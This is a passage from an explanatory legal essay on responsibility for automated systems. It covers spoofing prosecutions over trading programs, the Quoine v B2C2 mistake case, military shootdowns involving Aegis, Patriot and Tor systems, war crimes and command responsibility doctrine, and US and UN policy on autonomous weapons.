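His trading records were consistent with the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders stayed open that long.

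Coscia argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them and sometimes did. The Seventh Circuit replied that the deception was the false impression his orders gave of where the market was heading. He also argued that the government drew an artificial line between intending to trade under certain conditions and intending to cancel under certain conditions. The court answered that he had always intended to cancel the large orders.

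"Always" is a slight exaggeration, since a few of the large orders did fill. But a large order was cancelled when its time limit ran out or when somebody began to accept it, so it had very little chance of trading in full.

Coscia can't have thought about each of the more than 450,000 large orders the programs placed, but the court did not treat this as an obstacle to finding intent. He had decided in advance what would happen to every order, and he kept the programs running.

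The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison and two years of supervised release. He was the first trader convicted under the anti-spoofing law, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in August 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit followed its reasoning in Coscia's case when it upheld the wire fraud convictions of two precious-metals traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu.

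### The failed prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar

Coscia's programmer testified against him. In a second Chicago case, the trader testified against the programmer, and prosecutors failed to get a conviction.

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small software company. For $24,200, it wrote a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Sarao is best known for his alleged part in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, but Edge wrote the program after the crash.

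The program had a "Back-of-Book" function, which a federal court described in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020). The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and it moved an order to the back of the queue if the trader made it larger. When other traders joined the queue behind Sarao, the function made his order one contract smaller and then one contract larger, which put it last again. If someone still filled part of the order, the function immediately cancelled the rest.

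Prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, and the trial began in April 2019. Sarao testified that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But he admitted that the two had never agreed to spoof the market and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the trial ended.

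The jury still had to decide whether Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao's spoofing, which depended on whether he knew about it. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* reports that the judge called this a "thin case". The judge had refused to tell jurors that they could convict Thakkar for wilful blindness, which meant deliberately avoiding learning something he thought very likely. Ten of the twelve jurors favoured acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. Two weeks later the government dropped the case (Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019)).

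Thakkar's lawyer compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. That comparison is too generous, because Edge built the program to Sarao's specification and had recorded in writing that he "doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders, meaning he did not want anyone to fill them. A closer comparison is a mechanic who builds a hidden compartment into a customer's car. The mechanic may well suspect smuggling, but a jury would have to decide whether he knew.

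### Why the user was easier to convict

Prosecutors had to prove only Coscia's own intent, and he had both ordered the program and used it. Against Thakkar, they had to prove Sarao's intent, which Sarao admitted, and that Thakkar knew of it. The program's design is weaker evidence of that knowledge, because the same feature can have lawful uses. Thakkar's side said a trader might use the program for "fill and kill" orders, which cancel whatever part of an order does not trade immediately. A design is much harder to explain innocently when the person who chose it also used it in more than a thousand spoofed trades, as prosecutors said Sarao had.

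Prosecutors said they had not charged Park because he didn't know that Coscia planned to do anything wrong. That reason is not very convincing, because Park had heard his client ask for a "decoy", which sounds more incriminating than anything in Edge's written specification. Park was also valuable as a witness. At the appeal hearing, Judge Kenneth Ripple treated Park's testimony as critical to proving Coscia's intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

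Toolmakers are easier to hold liable in civil proceedings. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had also sued Thakkar and Edge. In 2020 Edge accepted, without admitting or denying its findings, a court order which found that it had written the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof. Edge paid $72,600, which was its original fee plus a penalty of twice that amount, and the CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*).

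The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) calls this a "case of first impression", meaning it raised a new legal question. But the parties had agreed on the findings, so the CFTC never had to prove at trial that Edge knew. The CFTC has since brought aiding-and-abetting claims against another engineer who did not trade, Nishad Singh of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That case also settled, in April 2026, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit and Aiding-and-Abetting Claims*.

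The jury in *Benavides* could hold Tesla liable for a defective product that contributed to the crash without finding that Tesla knew what McGee would do that evening. Accomplice liability for a crime requires a much closer connection to the user's plan.

### The trades at 250 times the market rate

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether two programs had made a valid contract when they traded overnight at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making there, placing regular orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with.

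On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. A setting that should have alerted staff was switched off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

Two customers, the firm Pulsar and Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because so few orders were left, Quoine's software wrongly calculated that the two customers might be unable to repay it. The software automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

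The best price available came from B2C2, a trading company whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program would keep running if it found too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine's software did not check whether the customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one customer, Pulsar, which had only about 13.5.

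Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of the warning to make it part of the contract.

### Unilateral mistake

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party from a contract if the other knew of that party's serious mistake. Suppose a jeweller means to offer a ring for $5,000 but types $50. A buyer who realises this and accepts cannot hold the jeweller to the $50 price.

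Singapore has two versions of the doctrine. Under the common law version, the mistake must be about a fundamental term of the contract, such as the price, and the other party must actually have known of it. The contract is then void, which means it never existed. The second version comes from equity, a body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. Under this version, the other party need not have known of the mistake if it ought to have known, but it must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until a court sets it aside.

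This is hard to apply when two programs make a contract at midnight. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, let alone that they resulted from a mistake.

### The majority's answer

Four of the five judges held that the knowledge that counted was the programmer's. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority also counted what he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, and what anyone running the program knew by then. Otherwise, a trader could learn of a fault, leave the program running to profit from it, and escape the doctrine.

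The majority asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They decided he was not. He wanted the program to keep working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he had reduced the fallback price, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. There was no evidence that he learned of Quoine's fault before the trades. The trial judge had called his choice of price opportunistic but not sinister.

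The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the terms. That was enough to defeat the common law version of the defence, whatever Boonen knew.

Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it defeated B2C2's separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. B2C2 did not get the bitcoin itself, because the price of bitcoin had risen so much that the trial judge thought ordering Quoine to hand it over would cause substantial hardship. The courts left the amount of damages for a later stage.

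### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it was anything other than a major error. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests that he saw it as a major error himself.

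Mance thought it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to foresee a particular mistake months ahead, and too demanding to require him to know that every trade at the fallback price would be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have made the trades voidable in equity, so that a court could still protect an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin.

The majority called this kind of test artificial because both sides had chosen to trade through programs without a last look at the terms, and a court should not add one afterwards. They read Boonen's email as evidence of what he knew after the trades. If anything, they thought someone who had planned to exploit the error would not have reacted that way.

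The majority's rule gives traders certainty. They often resell within seconds and need to know that the first trade will stand. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance replied that nobody had relied on those sales as a reason to refuse relief. His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate, but it would be much harder to apply to one at twice the rate during a panic.

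But the majority's rule favours people who don't watch their programs. B2C2 won because Boonen didn't notice the shrinking number of orders that week. If he had noticed and left the program running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost. The court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, which should catch a trader who deliberately looks away, but not one who is asleep.

The result itself is easier to defend. Quoine caused the fault and could easily have protected itself by including a cancellation clause and properly bringing it to users' attention. Mance objected that the same thing could happen without anyone being careless, for example if a mouse ate through a cable. The argument for enforcing a price of 250 times the market rate would be weaker in that case.

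### Reading intent from a design and fixing the date of knowledge

The two courts used the programs differently. In Chicago, the jury could treat the program as evidence, inferring what Coscia wanted from what he had asked Park to build and then checking that inference against his trading. In Singapore, the court first adopted a rule about whose knowledge mattered and during which period, then looked for evidence of what that person knew.

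The Singapore courts also considered Boonen's design. Boonen could explain why his program needed a fallback price, though a price of 250 times the market rate looks suspicious at first, much like an order that cancels itself when somebody accepts it. Coscia never gave a good reason for his second condition.

The Singapore rule was easy to apply to B2C2 because Boonen was both its programmer and a director, but in many companies those are different people. If the court in Coscia's case had considered only the programmer's mind, it would have examined Park's, and prosecutors believed that Park knew of no wrongdoing. Coscia might then have escaped conviction by hiring someone else to write the code. The Singapore majority referred to the person running the program, which helps to close this gap, but did not explain what happens when a programmer knows something that the company using the program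 does not.

### Programs that are not deterministic

The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's program could do only what Boonen had written it to do, so it made sense to trace a strange price back to him. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

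IMDA notes that many AI agents combine both kinds of component. A language model chooses the steps, which can vary, and fixed rules control which tools it may use. The majority's approach could cover a fixed rule, such as a spending limit that a programmer set at the wrong amount. It helps much less with a purchase that the model chose and nobody wrote into the code. Mance's test would be easier to extend to such a purchase, because it depends on how the deal would look to a reasonable trader, not on what the programmer foresaw.

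## Missile crews and commanders who shot down the wrong aircraft

The Singapore judges settled a dispute over an absurd trade by asking what a programmer had known. What people knew is also central when a missile crew shoots down a passenger plane or a friendly jet, because an honest belief that the target was hostile usually protects the crew from a war crimes charge. Crews using automated air defences killed 469 people when they shot down an airliner in 1988, two jets from their own side in 2003 and another airliner in 2020, and only Iran prosecuted anyone.

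### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus A300 for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

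Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis can fire at targets automatically, but that day Captain Rogers decided to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports in his *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code.

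Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance after the airliner had flown away. The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not display altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display that did not show the rate of climb or descent. Fogarty concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

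The crew radioed several warnings and got no answer, but they sent most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. One crew member also looked in a commercial timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly near a battle. A senior commander wanted to censure the ship's anti-air warfare officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci overruled him, and the Navy disciplined nobody. In 1990 Rogers received a medal for his service as the ship's captain.

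The investigators found that the captain was not at fault because his crew had misinformed him, and that the crew were not at fault because they were under stress. Each excuse is fairly persuasive, but together they meant that no one was held responsible for 290 deaths. The investigators also said little about whether Rogers should have been in that fight. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which the Navy had not told the public in 1988.

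### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British board of inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system also sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself but received no reply, probably because a power fault had disabled the equipment that would have answered.

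The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired believing they were acting in self-defence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to their battalion headquarters. Such a link might have given them a better picture of the air traffic. The board also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

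Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy in his F/A-18. This time the system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

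No court-martial followed either shootdown. The families could not realistically sue the US government, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars claims for injuries that American service members suffer in the course of their service, and a separate exception bars claims over combat.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised how the Army used the system. It ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That might have been sensible against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

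The Vincennes crew shot down Flight 655 because they believed each other instead of accurate data, so more human control would not have helped the passengers. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong. A general instruction to trust the machine would probably have prevented the first accident and made the second more likely. It is therefore hard to judge whether an operator was careful without knowing what the operator had reason to think about that particular system.

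### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences expected retaliation, but Iran did not close Tehran's airspace. A few hours later, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 soon after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

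The unit was using a Tor, a Russian-made mobile launcher with its own radar. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021) reported that the crew had moved the launcher and had not realigned it properly, so its north reference was off by more than 100 degrees. The radar detected an aircraft climbing away from the airport but showed it approaching from the south-west. The operator classified it as a threat and tried to report it, but the message never reached the coordination centre. He fired without the required permission.

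Canada, which lost 55 citizens, found this account incomplete. Its forensic team (2021) agreed that the operator had probably acted alone and found no evidence that anybody had planned the shootdown. But the team held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open, and for controls so poor that one misaligned launcher and one failed message could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner.

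In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people, sentencing the Tor's commander to 13 years in prison and the others to between one and three. Many of the families called the trial a sham because it did not include the leaders who had decided to keep flights running. The commander may well have deserved punishment, since he had fired without the required permission. He is also a good example of a moral crumple zone, because his conviction draws attention away from the people who sent civilian flights past his launcher.

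Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. An Ontario judge awarded the relatives of six victims C$107 million against Iran after finding that the missile strike was an intentional act of terrorism. That finding is weak evidence of intent because Iran did not defend the case, so the judge heard only one side. Collecting the money from Iran is difficult. In 2024 another Ontario judge ruled that the airline had not proved it was free of negligence in letting the flight depart, so an aviation treaty's limit on the compensation it owes does not apply.

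Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023 under a treaty that requires states to prevent attacks on civil aircraft and prosecute those responsible.

### Why American courts refused the Iran Air claims

After an army fighter on autopilot hit a light aircraft over Ohio in 1947, the victims' families recovered damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Relatives of some of Flight 655's passengers sued under the same Act and lost, because it excludes any claim arising from "the combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in time of war.

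In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first rejected the government's argument that courts could not hear such a case. It then held that the exception applied. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court read "time of war" to cover any significant armed conflict, and the two countries' forces had been fighting in the Gulf for months. The exception applied regardless of whether the crew had been careless, or even whether they had hit their intended target.

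The court gave three reasons for thinking Congress wanted this result. Tort law makes people more careful, but excessive caution can lose a battle. It compensates innocent victims, but war produces so many that it would be odd to compensate only the victims of negligence. It also punishes wrongdoers, and Congress would not have wanted to punish its own forces for mistakes in combat.

The argument about caution is the weakest of the three for air defence. The Patriot crews killed three allied airmen, so an army already has strong reasons to want its operators to check before they fire. The argument about compensation is better, because many more people died in that conflict from deliberate and lawful attacks than from mistakes, and their families had no claim either. But this supports a general compensation scheme at least as much as it supports paying nobody.

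The relatives had also sued companies that helped build Aegis. The Ninth Circuit rejected those claims. It held that federal law allows no duty of care towards people against whom the military directs force, and that allowing claims against manufacturers would undermine the exception. In *Benavides*, by contrast, a jury could make Tesla pay even though its customer was mostly to blame.

Iran had meanwhile sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who had died. Each family received $300,000 if the victim had been earning a wage and $150,000 if not. The money was *ex gratia*, meaning the United States paid it voluntarily, without accepting that it owed anything. In return Iran dropped the case, so the court did not rule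 on fault.

This gave the families money that American courts had refused them, but only after nearly eight years and only because their government took up the claim. Families whose government doesn't want to sue, or lacks bargaining power, cannot count on a similar payment.

### Dereliction of duty

Dereliction of duty is the most likely charge against a careless member of a missile crew. Under Article 92 of the American military's criminal code, prosecutors must prove that the defendant had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. They do not have to prove intent to cause harm. Someone who tries their best but lacks the ability to perform the duty is not guilty.

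A prosecutor could have used Fogarty's findings to make a case against the Vincennes operator who reported that the aircraft was descending, because his display showed the correct altitude. The defence would have answered that he misread it during a gunfight, with less than four minutes to identify the aircraft. A military jury might well have accepted that defence.

Other cases suggest that it would have. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers on a radar plane, and the jury acquitted him of dereliction of duty. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. Prosecutors first charged him with manslaughter, but a general eventually found him guilty of dereliction at a disciplinary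 hearing instead, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

### Precautions in attack

Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, those who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but most of these duties also bind states as customary law.

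"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A crew with one minute can do little more than check its displays and call headquarters. The people who sent the battery forward had weeks, so they could feasibly have waited for the communications equipment or loaded better criteria for identifying missiles. The article covers them too if they planned the attack or decided on it, though it is debatable whether positioning a defensive battery counts as planning an attack.

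A failure to take precautions makes the state responsible under international law. It is not automatically a war crime by any individual.

### The mental element of a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires that a defendant acted with intent and knowledge, which includes knowing the relevant facts. For a consequence such as a death, the defendant must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

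Captain Rogers's case shows how the test works, although the statute did not exist in 1988 and neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the court. He meant to destroy the aircraft but believed it was a fighter, so he did not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime, and the mistake does not have to be reasonable. Even careless commanders therefore escape conviction if they sincerely believed the target was military. However, if the mistake was unreasonable, judges may doubt that the commander truly made it.

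Courts disagree on whether recklessness is enough to convict. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read Article 30 as requiring near-certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough. In *Galić* (2003), trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who attacks civilians recklessly can be guilty of attacking them "wilfully". Under that approach, a commander who fired at an unidentified aircraft without caring whether it was an airliner could be convicted.

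### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes that other people committed. The modern doctrine began with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945 while they murdered thousands of civilians. An American military commission sentenced him to death without requiring prosecutors to show that he had ordered the killings. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand and held that commanders have a duty to take the measures within their power to control their troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because American forces had destroyed Yamashita's communications and then blamed him for losing control.

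Murphy's objection has since influenced the law. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires proof that the commander knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known. The table shows the main elements and what happens to them if an autonomous weapon replaces the troops.

| What prosecutors must prove under Article 28 | With human troops | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
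| Forces under the commander committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction | Soldiers murdered civilians | A machine has no intent and is not a legal person, so it commits no crime |
| The commander had effective command and control | The troops generally obeyed the commander | The commander may be able to limit the weapon or switch it off |
| The commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to | Reports of killings reached headquarters | Tests or earlier accidents revealed a danger |
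| The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes | The commander left the unit in place and investigated nobody | The commander left the weapon on; nobody can punish it |
| The crimes resulted from the failure to exercise proper control | Proper discipline would have stopped the murders | Withdrawing the weapon would have stopped the attack |

Most of these elements could be adapted. A commander who receives three reports of a weapon firing at ambulances has as much warning as one whose soldiers are doing so, and can stop it more easily, since switching off a machine doesn't depend on soldiers obeying an order. The main obstacle is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software that misclassifies a target has not committed one.

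The same obstacle exists with human crews. If the Vincennes operators honestly mistook an airliner for a fighter, they committed no war crime, and without a crime no admiral could bear command responsibility. Automation makes this situation more common because machines, unlike some of the soldiers they replace, never act with criminal intent.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine itself. The programmer may have warned the army that the system could choose wrongly, and the more a system learns for itself, the less its programmer can predict or control it. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible for a choice of target that the commander neither made nor could foresee.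 He thought the machine could not be responsible because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Since he believed that a just war requires somebody to answer for civilian deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a legal version of this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They accepted that a person who used such a weapon to kill civilians deliberately would be guilty of a crime. But if the attack was unintended, they argued, no one would have the intent that direct liability requires, commanders could not be held responsible without a guilty subordinate, and military immunity would block most civil claims.

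Defenders of existing law reply that critics should look for fault in the decision to deploy a weapon. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that somebody always makes that decision and is directly liable if it is criminal. Holding that person liable doesn't require treating the weapon as a soldier. For example, commanders personally commit a crime if they send a system that cannot distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle into a crowded city, knowing what it will do there.

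This is a good answer to cases of obvious misuse, but it is less helpful when a weapon usually works. Suppose a system misidentifies a civilian vehicle in 1 per cent of its attacks, and a commander uses it in 500 attacks. The chance of at least one mistake is more than 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. But armies that use artillery know that some shells in a long campaign will hit civilians, and courts do not treat every artillery commander as a war criminal. A court would probably look at each attack separately, and the risk in each is only 1 per cent, far below what Article 30 requires.

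The commander might still be guilty of a lesser offense. If a reasonable officer would have read the test results and kept the weapon away from roads, deploying it near one could be dereliction, or manslaughter if the carelessness was extreme. Sparrow's claim that nobody can ever be responsible is therefore too strong. The more realistic problem is that armies would have to bring these charges against their own officers, and the American military brought none after the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003.

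Sparrow's argument also depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. A commander who ignores a known type of failure can be at fault without foreseeing the particular mistake, just as a company can be at fault without foreseeing exactly how its trading agent will lose people's money. If nobody could have anticipated the failure at all, it seems right that no individual should go to prison. Victims would still need compensation and manufacturers would still need a reason to build safer weapons, but criminal law is not very good at providing either.

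### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, addressed both needs in *War Torts* (2016). International law has well-developed rules on war crimes but nothing much like tort law for victims of war. Crootof proposed holding states liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war, including unintended ones caused by autonomous weapons.

Victims would not have to find the programmer whose code failed or prove what a commander was thinking. Liability would fall on the state, which is best placed to prevent another accident because it chose the weapon and can test it, restrict it or stop buying it. This resembles the British insurance rule for self-driving cars, under which victims are compensated before others argue about fault. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

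States are already responsible in principle for their forces' violations of international law and must make reparation, but this duty is hard to enforce. Individuals usually cannot bring a claim for reparation themselves, foreign courts generally have to respect a state's immunity, and a state's own courts may refuse the claim, as the Ninth Circuit did. War torts would therefore need a new tribunal or claims commission, and governments would have to agree to pay for mistakes that currently cost them little.

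Some governments might also choose to pay compensation rather than take more care. That objection would be more serious if liability replaced prosecution, but Crootof intends it to exist alongside criminal law. The 1996 settlement shows that a government can set an amount of compensation for civilian deaths and pay it. That payment depended on diplomacy. Under a war torts scheme, victims would have a right to claim compensation, and someone would have to establish what had gone wrong.

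### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has a written policy on how much of the decision to use force may be left to a machine. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A human therefore doesn't have to approve every shot. The human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the system. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

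Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. These officials must verify, among other things, that the system completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stops or prompts for more instructions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

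The directive exempts certain defensive systems from the review. An operator must supervise them and be able to stop them, and they must target equipment, not people, to protect bases, ships or vehicles from attacks that leave little time to react. This closely describes how Aegis and Patriot are usually used. The exemption is reasonable because a person may be too slow to stop a volley of missiles. But short warnings also made the mistakes of 1988 and 2003 hard to catch, and a supervisor who has one minute and is shown a false track may see no reason to intervene.

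These systems must still meet other requirements, some of which address the earlier failures. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, and the controls must make clear which actions the system will take and which the person must take. The battery that fired at White's F/A-18 when its launchers became ready would have trouble meeting that standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that operators and commanders must be trained to understand the system's limits in realistic conditions.

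The directive partly supports Schmitt's argument, because it requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An officer who ignored that duty might face a dereliction charge. But the directive doesn't give injured civilians a legal claim or change what prosecutors must prove for a war crime.

### The overdue update

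On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no update was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version.

The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the use of AI. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment.

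The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders answer for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention mistaken attacks. By its own terms, the memorandum gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. The Council on Foreign Relations gave a broader description when it introduced an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, saying that the memorandum "vests accountability for AI use within the military chain of command".

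Congress may put part of the policy into a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require systems that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, but that it does not explain what human judgment would involve. The reporting duty could matter more than the general language about responsibility, because outsiders can't hold anyone to account for an accident they never hear about.

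A larger gap may concern software that recommends targets without firing at them. Under the directive, a system that finds, tracks and ranks targets counts as "semi-autonomous" and needs no senior review if an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not amount to control when AI leaves so little time to question it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tornado's crew died in roughly that situation, when a person who could hardly check the system's classification authorised a launch based on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid scrutiny by having a person give the final approval.

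### The UN talks in November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

Their five-day review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide what it would contain. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from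 big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the wording left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

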